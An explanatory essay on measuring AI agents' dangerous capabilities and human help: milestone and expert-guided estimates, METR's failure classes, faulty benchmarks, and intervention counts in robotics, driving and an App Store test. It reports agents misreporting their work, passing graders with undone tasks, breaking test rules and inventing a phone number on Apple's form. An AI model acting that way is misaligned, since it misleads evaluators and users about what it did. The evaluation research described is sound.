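Partial credit does not estimate how often an agent would finish a task, which may be the figure an evaluator most needs when the task is dangerous. If the chance is one in several hundred, estimating it from ordinary runs takes a great many of them. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more efficient method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided each task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, they started the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones and measured how often it succeeded. They then multiplied these rates to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task.

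Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 1 time in 20. Its chance of finishing is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 would fail at the first stage and provide no data on the second. There is a 78% chance that none of the 100 would finish, and the evaluator would then estimate the agent's chance of finishing as zero.

With milestones, the evaluator runs each stage 100 times and can expect about five successes in each. Total computation is similar because each run covers only part of the task. For a true success rate of 0.25%, the typical error in the estimate falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.16, which makes the variance about 9.5 times smaller.

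A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested the method in 2024. The team wrote ten automatically graded tasks, such as debugging a script and using its output in a calculation, or following puzzles through a series of folders. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the rest. The team ran every stage and every complete task 100 times, then compared the milestone estimates with the measured success rates.

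The method worked well when the team counted a run as complete only if the agent had submitted every intermediate result in the right order. The measured rate fell within the 97.5% interval around the estimate on nine of the ten tasks. The method did much worse when only the final output counted, which is usually what matters in practice. On seven tasks, the measured rate was above the interval. Two of those rates were less than two percentage points above it, which could be chance, since 100 runs do not determine the true rate exactly. Other gaps were large. In a task about quantities of the refrigerant freon, the estimate from the milestones was 56%, but the agent got the final answer right in 91% of runs.

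The agents found routes that the milestones did not cover. One milestone in a mathematical task expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Agents also guessed an intermediate result, skipped a step, or reached a milestone without submitting proof of it. The milestone estimate therefore tends to be too low, which is dangerous when an evaluator wants to show that an agent is unlikely to succeed.

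The method suits a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, in which the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. It does not suit fixing several bugs in a program, because the agent can fix them in any order.

The starting point of each stage also affects the estimated success rate. DeepMind used solutions written by people, while the MATS team normally started later stages from the agent's own successful work. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the first stage only 7 times in 100, and all seven solutions were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second stage started from these solutions and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. The measured rate was 1%. A clean starting point can therefore be a form of help, even if nobody intervenes during the run.

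### What if the agent fails at every milestone?

DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 1.0 models included a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Both Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra failed all ten runs at every stage. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a complete attempt would succeed.

But an agent in the real world may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the risk then depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose the agent in the earlier two-stage example makes 20 attempts, each at one stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs two successes in a row and has about a 4% chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, any two successes are enough, and its chance is 26%.

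More generally, let p be the chance of passing each of k stages and B the number of attempts. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is approximately Bpᵏ if every failure erases all progress, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if no failure does. For a four-stage task, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the chance of finishing by 2 under the first formula and by 16 under the second.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the record of 40 failures. If each failure erases all progress, the record is enough to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that limit for only up to 10 attempts. A person who restores the last good state after every failure would move an agent from the first case to the second without giving it any hints.

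These limits rest on the strong assumptions that the agent does not improve during its attempts, does not find another route, and is no more successful from the states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones. The milestone tests do not check any of these assumptions, and other routes were common in the MATS experiment.

### The price of a hint in bits

When an agent fails a stage every time, multiplication gives an estimate of zero, whether the agent is close to succeeding or has no chance. For these cases, DeepMind used a method called expert best-of-N. The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the tests, applies it only to stages where all ten unguided runs failed.

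At each step, the model proposes N possible actions, 16 by default. The software lists them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert chooses the first one that makes progress. Choosing the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

| Position of the chosen action | Cost in bits | Implied probability |
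|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 4th | 4.3 | 1 in 20 |
| 16th | 8.1 | 1 in 272 |

The formula comes from assuming that the i-th action is the right one with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), since these probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. To estimate the agent's chance of finishing, the evaluator adds up the bits for all steps and raises 2 to the negative of that total.

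The score counts one bit of help even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. Suppose a task has 20 trivial steps and the model's first choice is right every time. The expert has contributed nothing, but the total is 20 bits, which implies a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success for an agent that almost never fails.

An evaluator can't fix this with a table that converts bits into success rates either, because two tasks with almost the same score could have very different success rates. For example, a task with eight trivial steps scores 8 bits, and a task with one very hard step, at which the model's first 15 suggestions are useless, scores 8.1.

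A different formula could lower the score less when the agent's first choice is correct. If it assumed that the first choice was right 95% of the time, 20 correct first choices would imply a 36% chance of success. But to choose 95% rather than 50% or 99.9%, the evaluator would have to know how reliable the agent is at each step, which is what the test is meant to measure.

The MATS team found the same problem in practice. Its simplest task asked the agent to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. Across the ten tasks, the estimates bore little relation to the measured rates. The experiment was small, with ten proposed actions per step and three guided runs per task, but even with more runs, the method would penalize correct first choices.

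The bits may still be useful for comparing two agents on the same task, and DeepMind's stated aim was to distinguish agents close to an ability from those far from it. But an agent that takes many small steps will use more bits than one that does the same work in a few large steps. Two experts may also disagree about which action makes progress.

### Counting the useful suggestions

The MATS team proposed the Expert Completion Ratio as an alternative. The model again suggests several actions at each step, but the expert counts how many would make progress and then continues with the best one. If 3 of 10 suggestions are useful, the estimated success rate for that step is about 30%. The evaluator multiplies the rates for all steps to estimate the overall success rate. A step at which all ten suggestions work now lowers that estimate very little.

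The table compares the three methods on five of the ten tasks. The measured rate counts only the final output.

| Task | Measured success | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Work out quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Write linked number scripts | 76% | 67% | 14% | 65% |
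| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Over all ten tasks, the Expert Completion Ratio differed from the measured rate by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N and 14 for milestones. It is much more accurate than expert best-of-N, which it was meant to replace, but not accurate enough to support a decision about a dangerous ability. The MATS team advised against using any of these estimates for critical decisions. The ratio's one advantage over milestones is that it also works for tasks with no obvious stages.

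The method assumes that an agent can never succeed after a suggestion that makes no progress, which is badly wrong for an agent that can recover from mistakes. Suppose 8 of 10 suggestions are useful at each of 20 steps. The ratio implies that the agent would finish about 1% of its runs (0.8²⁰). If the other suggestions are harmless, such as opening the wrong folder, and the agent tries again, it may finish nearly all its runs. The error will grow as agents get better at recovering.

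It also assumes that every useful suggestion leads to an equally good position. The expert always continues with the best suggestion, while the agent alone would sometimes choose a useful but clumsy action that makes the next step harder. This raises the estimate. The two errors have opposite effects but may not cancel out.

### Interventions in robotics and driving

Counting interventions is simpler because the evaluator only has to record what people did. The calculation with one or two small fixes per run uses this kind of count, and Kapoor and colleagues record interventions in their real-world tests. Engineers testing robots and driverless cars used the same measure years earlier and ran into its weaknesses.

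DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Robotics Challenge to encourage the development of robots that could work in disaster areas. At the 2013 trials, robots earned separate credit for partial progress and for independence. A robot could earn up to three points for completing the parts of a task and a fourth if nobody had intervened.

At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. If a robot fell and its team had to set it upright, the team lost ten minutes. Three teams completed all eight tasks, so time decided the winner. The South Korean team KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and the second team needed 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Adding a ten-minute penalty to KAIST's time would have put it behind the second team.

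A fixed time penalty puts help and speed on one scale, and it lets a robot continue after a fall so the judges can see what it does next. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary. With a two-minute penalty, KAIST could have fallen two more times and still won.

The penalty covered only physical help. Human operators guided the robots remotely throughout the course, over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. So a robot that finished without a penalty had still relied on human guidance, which matters when judging whether an AI agent finished alone. An evaluator who counts how often people restart an agent, but not the advice they give it in a chat window, would also miss this kind of help.

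For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver to count and report their own disengagements. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or when the driver had to take control for safety. Journalists and companies then compared the cars by miles driven per disengagement.

In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000. Six disengagements are far too few to establish that Baidu's cars needed help less often. A car with a true average of anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles between disengagements could plausibly have produced Baidu's result by chance. The companies also drove on different roads. A car on a quiet suburban street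 needs less help than the same car in the middle of San Francisco, just as an agent needs less help with an easy task.

The companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, shows how difficult that is. Google's drivers had taken control for safety 69 times. The company replayed these events in a simulator and found that, without the takeover, the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

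The drivers in the other 56 takeovers had to decide before they could know whether their help was needed, so these takeovers were not mistakes. They resemble the cases in which web users stopped an agent before a purchase as a precaution. For software agents, an evaluator can check afterwards whether the help was needed by resuming the run without it, as Huang and colleagues did in their control runs.

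Public comparison can also make the count less reliable. A company that wants a low number can test on easier roads or classify doubtful takeovers as unnecessary. It might even encourage drivers to wait longer before taking control, which would be dangerous. Similarly, a developer who reports interventions per task can choose easier tasks.

Time is often a better measure of the burden on the user than the number of interventions. Suppose one agent needs a 30-second correction on each of ten tasks, while another needs a single correction that takes an hour. The first agent needs ten times as many interventions but takes up only five minutes of the user's time. Any time the user spends supervising should also count.

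Neither the count nor the time includes mistakes that nobody notices. For example, the librarian might believe the agent's report that the page is complete when it hasn't been published. Yuan said that agents on OSWorld 2.0 often submit a task as complete when information is still missing.

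## Which failures belong to the agent and which to the test?

Partial credit and intervention counts attribute every shortfall to the agent. Sometimes the evaluator is at fault, because the grader rejected correct work or the agent never received a file it needed. In other cases the agent made a mistake so easy to correct that the failure is poor evidence about the model. Evaluators who want to treat these cases differently need rules for telling them apart, and METR published a detailed set in March 2024.

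### METR's three classes

The guidelines are meant for estimating how capable a model could become with a moderate amount of further work. A failure's class therefore depends on how easily somebody could fix it, not on who caused it.

A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small change would remove it and also work on practically all other tasks. The change might be a little training data, an adjustment to the scaffold or a bug fix. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. A tradeoff failure is easy to fix on one task or type of task, but the fix may cause problems on others.

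| Class | Examples from METR's lists | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Correct it |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, forgets the goal or struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Let it stand |
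| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Correct it, or try to fix it beforehand and let any remaining cases stand |

Bugs always count as spurious failures, whether they are in the agent's code, the task or the computers that run the test. The spurious class therefore includes both the evaluator's mistakes and the model's bad habits.

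METR gives three signs that an agent's failure is spurious. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct it without subject expertise or special knowledge of the task. GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise examples of it accurately. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, but misjudging the budget in both directions is a real one.

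A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if a short text at the start of every task would supply that knowledge, for example by giving the current date or explaining the tools. The failure is real if the agent needs a hint that applies only to the task at hand.

The lost password in the library example could go into any of the three classes. If the agent habitually saves passwords in temporary folders and one general sentence in every prompt would stop it, the failure is spurious. If it ignored the warning because it is bad at using earlier information, the failure is real. The scaffold had also dropped the part of the history in which the agent created the password, and METR lists that kind of loss as a tradeoff, since a scaffold that keeps everything can run out of context space on other tasks.

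Loops are similarly hard to classify. METR's list of spurious failures includes frequently choosing the same unhelpful action, while its list of tradeoffs includes pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long. The GPT-4 agent that kept clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's website fits both descriptions.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet used the scheme in a full evaluation or tested whether the classes were natural groups that behaved as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

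### Correcting failures without choosing the score

An evaluator who may correct some failures and not others has a lot of influence over the result. METR limits this by dividing the tasks into a development set, where evaluators may experiment, and a test set, which provides the reported score.

On the development set, the evaluators find the most important causes of failure, try to remove them and run the agent again. They must also make a good-faith effort to fix real failures, because a better scaffold or more training may help. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or fixed the top five and found that new types keep appearing.

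They then run the test set and correct the remaining spurious failures in any of the three ways described for the library page: fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The last method can inflate the score considerably, because agents often fail even after someone fixes their error.

The separate test set also protects against fixes that only work on particular tasks. If the agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, or fails in different ways on the two, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks.

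An outside reviewer can check the evaluators' work by reading the test-set transcripts. For each run counted as a failure, the evaluators must summarize what happened and why. The reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a tradeoff, or that the evaluators had an accepted reason for leaving it, for example because it never appeared on the development set.

Evaluators must also not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. METR treats a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. A developer could otherwise make a dangerous model look safe by dismissing its successes. METR therefore sets a stricter standard for correcting spurious successes, in which a bug gives wrong work a high score. Evaluators should change and rerun such a task only if a bug makes it clearly differ from its specification, or if a new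 human baseline shows that it has become significantly easier.

These rules raise the score. That suits a safety test, where underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake, but a firm that wants to leave an agent working overnight would overestimate the agent's ability.

### How many failures are spurious?

METR tested an early version of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed seemed to be spurious, including incorrect use of the tools provided (OpenAI, *o1 system card*, 2024). These failures occurred after METR had adapted its scaffold to the model.

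The adaptation made a large difference. In a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. In the adapted scaffold, where it chose among six options at each step, o1 outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the simple scaffold, and did about as well as people given two hours per task. Claude did not have the adapted scaffold, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows how misleading o1's first score would have been.

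A METR researcher explained in an online discussion that the organisation's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad, so the 70% figure does not mean that 70% of the failures were trivial. The researcher estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classed as spurious could be fixed with a small amount of effort.

Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) are spurious. Its score is 40% if nobody corrects anything and 82% if the evaluator counts every spurious failure as a success. If only half of the spurious failures are easy to fix, and every fix leads to a success, the score is 61%.

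For newer models, METR has also recalculated results without the tasks that caused spurious failures. In its late-2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, staff reviewed many failed runs by an early version of the model, as they had for GPT-5. Some failures seemed genuine. Others happened because the task was ambiguous or assumed that the agent could do something its tools did not allow. METR removed seven such tasks and re-estimated the 50% time horizon. It also checked how much the result depended on 14 runs in which the model clearly broke the rules, which it normally scores as failures.

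| Scoring of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Rule-breaking successes accepted | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

The most generous treatment nearly doubles the standard estimate. But all four figures lie within the standard estimate's 95% interval (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), and METR found that none of them would change its assessment of the risk.

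Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. The faults had therefore lowered both models' scores by the same proportion and left the comparison between them unchanged. METR warned that the procedure was highly biased because staff had looked for faults only in failed runs, so they would have missed faulty tasks that let bad work pass.

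Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. If 7 tasks in 100 are impossible, they account for 7 of the 60 failures of an agent that completes 40 tasks, but 7 of the 10 failures of one that completes 90. METR estimated the effect at the top of its scale by combining any agent's best result on each task into one imaginary agent. That agent had a horizon of about 10 hours on all tasks and more than 15.5 hours without the seven faulty ones.

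### When the test is wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. The first, task validity, is that an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader should pass the agent if and only if the agent has completed the task. A missing file violates the first condition, and a grader that rejects correct answers violates the second.

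Many tests violate one or both. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported that 25.7% of the tasks had at least one major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The share was 20.6% for tests of agents and tool use, 14.1% for programming and 42.2% for safety.

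The researchers distinguish faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. For example, an agent might be told to sort some records but not that the grader accepts only one particular order. It might have to inspect a project's history with a program that nobody installed. Or the grader might reject correct output for lacking a line break at the end.

Since an AI agent did the audit, some of its findings are wrong. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all 168 benchmarks, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major fault. When Wang and colleagues removed faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

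OpenAI found that faults were even more common among tasks that models often fail. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

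The most common problem was that the tests required details that the task did not. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail. Other tests checked for work that nobody had requested. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two more.

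If agents failed all 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining gap to 100% could have come from the test. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the unstated requirement from the software's release notes, so the faulty task tested memory instead of programming.

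OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later found similar problems there and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, published in July 2026, an automated procedure flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two. In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

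Adding the share of broken tasks to a model's score would be a mistake, because agents passed some of those tasks, perhaps by guessing or remembering hidden requirements. The top models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but the maximum would have been 72.6% if the 200 flagged tasks had been impossible to pass. The Decoder also reports that some tests were so shallow that they accepted incomplete solutions.

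OpenAI had seen undeserved passes in its own tests of o1. The model and its predecessors occasionally passed the automatic grader on two of the hardest tasks, including one to set up a server running a specified language model. When staff read all the passing transcripts, they found that the agents had left major parts of each task undone without mentioning it. In several runs, the agent had installed an easier model instead. OpenAI did not count these runs as passes.

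Undeserved passes may be common when a task restricts how the agent should work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which, in 27% to 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the correct final state but violated the required procedure. An evaluator who examines only failures will miss these cases.

### Can reviewers agree on who was at fault?

It can be difficult to tell whether the agent or the test failed, even with the full transcript. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures in computer-use benchmarks for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They found that the grader had rejected acceptable work in 16 runs and that the task was broken in another 7. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In 5 more runs, the evidence was not sufficient to decide.

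Two AI models and two groups of people independently judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models had disagreed. The share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 grading errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who keeps only a text record may therefore blame the agent for a failure that a screenshot would have explained.

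The agent was still responsible for most of the failures. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, it failed mainly because it repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. An attentive person could have spotted this at once, which is METR's first sign of a spurious failure. But a user who had left the agent alone would have come back to an unfinished task.

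Some faults appear long after a test is finished, because the websites it depends on change. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), graders for the Chrome tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, underestimated performance by 28% because their references to parts of web pages no longer worked.

Live websites may also block agents. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have used WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 real websites. Some of the sites, including Amazon, now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or refuse access when a visitor appears to be a program. Under METR's guidelines, such a block is a bug in the task if it affects only the agent. But the developers of two agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, counted CAPTCHAs and outages as failures, and most others did not report how they had handled them.

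The developers also differed in which tasks they removed. The team behind the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. The team then had people recheck only the runs its automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown.

Reviewing only the failed runs can raise the score but not lower it. Suppose an agent really completes 60 of 100 tasks and the grader is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. The grader passes 48 of the good runs and 8 of the bad ones, for a score of 56%. If people then correct all the wrongly failed runs, the score rises to 68%, which is above the true 60% because the 8 undeserved passes remain. METR's review of failed runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same weakness, although METR separately searched for successes that broke the rules.

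In their revised version of the benchmark, Akkil and colleagues allow human help only with CAPTCHAs on sites that the task requires. Evaluators may repeat a run after an outage or another external problem, but not after an agent error, which includes bugs in the agent's software. METR's guidelines treat such bugs as spurious because METR aims to measure the underlying model rather than a finished product, whose crashes would affect its users.

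Under the revised rules, OpenAI's web agent Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original benchmark. The difference can't be attributed to the rules alone, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to use a specified website.

### Did people in the human baseline get help?

When an evaluator compares agents with people, both should face the same faults and get the same fixes. If a contractor can report a broken download and get a new link, an agent with the same problem should get one too. Otherwise the comparison partly measures who had access to the evaluator.

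METR's guidelines do not specify what technical help people may receive during a baseline, but they cover faults that affect only the agent. They count a task as having a bug if people implicitly used information that the agent could not access, if a website blocks programs but lets people in, or if the task depends on real time. For example, a person can answer a prompt immediately, but an agent may have to wait for a busy model and find that the page has expired.

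Even without help, people can gain a hidden advantage over agents from how evaluators use the results. METR's time horizons rely on the working times of people who succeeded. Suppose ten people attempt a task, a faulty file stops five of them, and the other five finish in two hours. The evaluator records the task as two hours long, which doesn't reflect the fault. If the same file stops half of an agent's runs, those runs count as failures on a two-hour task and lower the agent's horizon. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator would have to repair the file for both people and agents, or exclude the affected runs for both.

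### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained wildly different results depending on how it classified certain runs. The model broke the rules of the test in a larger share of its runs than any public model METR had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
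|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. Human help doesn't explain the difference, because all three come from the same runs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice of whether to count such runs as failures or passes had changed the horizon by only about an hour.

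The middle figure, which leaves out the disputed runs, is not a reasonable compromise. Without those runs, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting a run that broke the rules as a failure is right if the claim is that the agent can finish the task within the rules. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success assumes that the model would have solved it properly, and the run provides no evidence of that.

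The test may also be partly responsible. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model breaks the rules. If a bug in a task made the violation possible, the evaluators could fix it and run the task again, as the 2024 guidelines allow for spurious successes. Unlike reclassifying the old runs, this would show whether the model can solve the task legitimately.

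METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

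## How do open-ended real-world tests record human help?

METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had many runs to reclassify. Researchers who test an agent on one long real-world task often have only one run. To judge how much the agent did by itself, readers then need to know when and why people helped.

Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. They list five typical features, though a test need not have all of them:

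- The agent deals with real users, services or platforms instead of a closed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on one another.
- There is only one task, or a small number.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has little to do with the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the transcripts, not on an average score.

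An ordinary benchmark can have hundreds of tasks, so nobody can stand by to solve every CAPTCHA or restart every crashed program, and the score partly reflects how often agents meet such obstacles. In a single long run, a person can clear the obstacle and see what the agent does next. This helps provide the early warning that Kapoor and colleagues want, although they accept that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

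### An iPhone app and five interventions

The same researchers started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. In the first evaluation, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the paperwork. A developer has to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers.

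The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts for email, Apple development and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight person-hours and $50 of model use. The team also did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the scaffold faults they found. The dry runs probably lowered the final count of interventions, because repairs made during them counted as preparation rather than as interventions.

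The team told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. They also told it that it could freely hand over some tasks, such as CAPTCHAs, because they feared it might otherwise not ask for help even when it should. They checked on its progress once a day.

The agent took 45 minutes to build an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which about $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to delegate these checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

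People intervened five times:

| What the agent needed from a person | Reason | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder to use credentials it already had | It could not find them | Avoidable |
| Approval of a two-factor login prompt | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Unavoidable |
| A login to the Apple developer account | It had to ask the team to log in | Unavoidable |
| A restart of OpenClaw | The program had crashed | Unavoidable |
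| Permission to release the app | App Store policy | Unavoidable |

The essay in which Kapoor and colleagues first described the test lists the login separately. Their later paper also reports four unavoidable interventions but names only three kinds, leaving out the login. Someone else might have counted the login and the two-factor prompt as one event, since even a careful count depends on where one intervention ends and the next begins.

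The avoidable intervention was small. The agent got stuck while monitoring Apple's review and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the credentials it had received earlier and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent briefly searched its memory but did not try to sign in. Instead, it found a key, stored in the hidden folder where it was supposed to be, that let it query Apple's system without a login.

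Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a memory management problem, not a gap in capability. That is reasonable when judging whether the model can operate Apple's system, but harder to accept when judging whether the agent can work alone for ten days. Under METR's guidelines, the lapse would probably count as a real failure.

### The mistake that nobody corrected

Apple's review form asked for a phone number. The agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the team for a real one. Nobody noticed until a later review of the logs, and Apple approved the app.

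The intervention count therefore leaves this error out. In the summary of their essay, Kapoor and colleagues reported two errors, one of which required an intervention. The abstract of the later paper mentions only the "single avoidable manual intervention", although the paper discusses the phone number at length. Both statements are accurate, but someone who reads only the abstract will think the run had fewer errors than it did.

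If the agent had asked for a number, the team would have recorded six interventions instead of five. The sixth would have been unavoidable, because even a competent agent would have had to ask for a number it did not have. But the agent may not have known how the team would classify the request. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged it to minimize visible requests, even if that meant inventing data. If they are right, telling the agent that interventions would be counted made the count less informative.

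They now recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time and flag anything odd. That might have caught the phone number before the form went to Apple. It would also have given people more chances to step in, so the same agent could have had more recorded interventions under better supervision.

### Is "one avoidable intervention" a fair summary?

The phrase accurately describes how often a failure by the agent led a person to step in, if one accepts the team's classification. The crash is the least certain case. Kapoor and colleagues blamed it on infrastructure and describe this as a judgement call. Akkil and colleagues' rules for web agents count bugs in an agent's own software as agent errors, and OpenClaw was part of the agent. Under those rules, the agent would have been responsible for two of the five interventions.

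The phrase also leaves out the quality of the work. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the store had visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers accepted the app without any substantive objection, so the agent never had to work out the reason for a rejection and resubmit the app, a task for which it might have needed more help.

Under a strict no-help rule, the attempt would have counted as a failure. But Apple requires a person to approve the release, so no agent could have passed without breaking that policy, and the failure would have been due to the policy rather than the agent's ability.

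A more useful strict rule would allow the four unavoidable interventions and forbid the reminder about the credentials. The result under that rule is unknown because there was no control run without the reminder. The agent had already submitted the app, and it might have found the key on a second search or seen Apple's decision in its email. It might also have stayed stuck until someone checked on it.

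The unavoidable interventions matter more to the team's warning about spam than the avoidable one. A spammer could probably prevent the credentials problem with a line in the instructions. Eight hours of setup, spread over a thousand apps, comes to 29 seconds per app. Apple's block on simulated clicks is a more serious obstacle, at least if a person has to confirm a login for every few submissions. The approval before release is weaker protection, because the agent asked for it on the team's instructions, which were meant to comply with Apple's policy, and a spammer could leave that instruction out.

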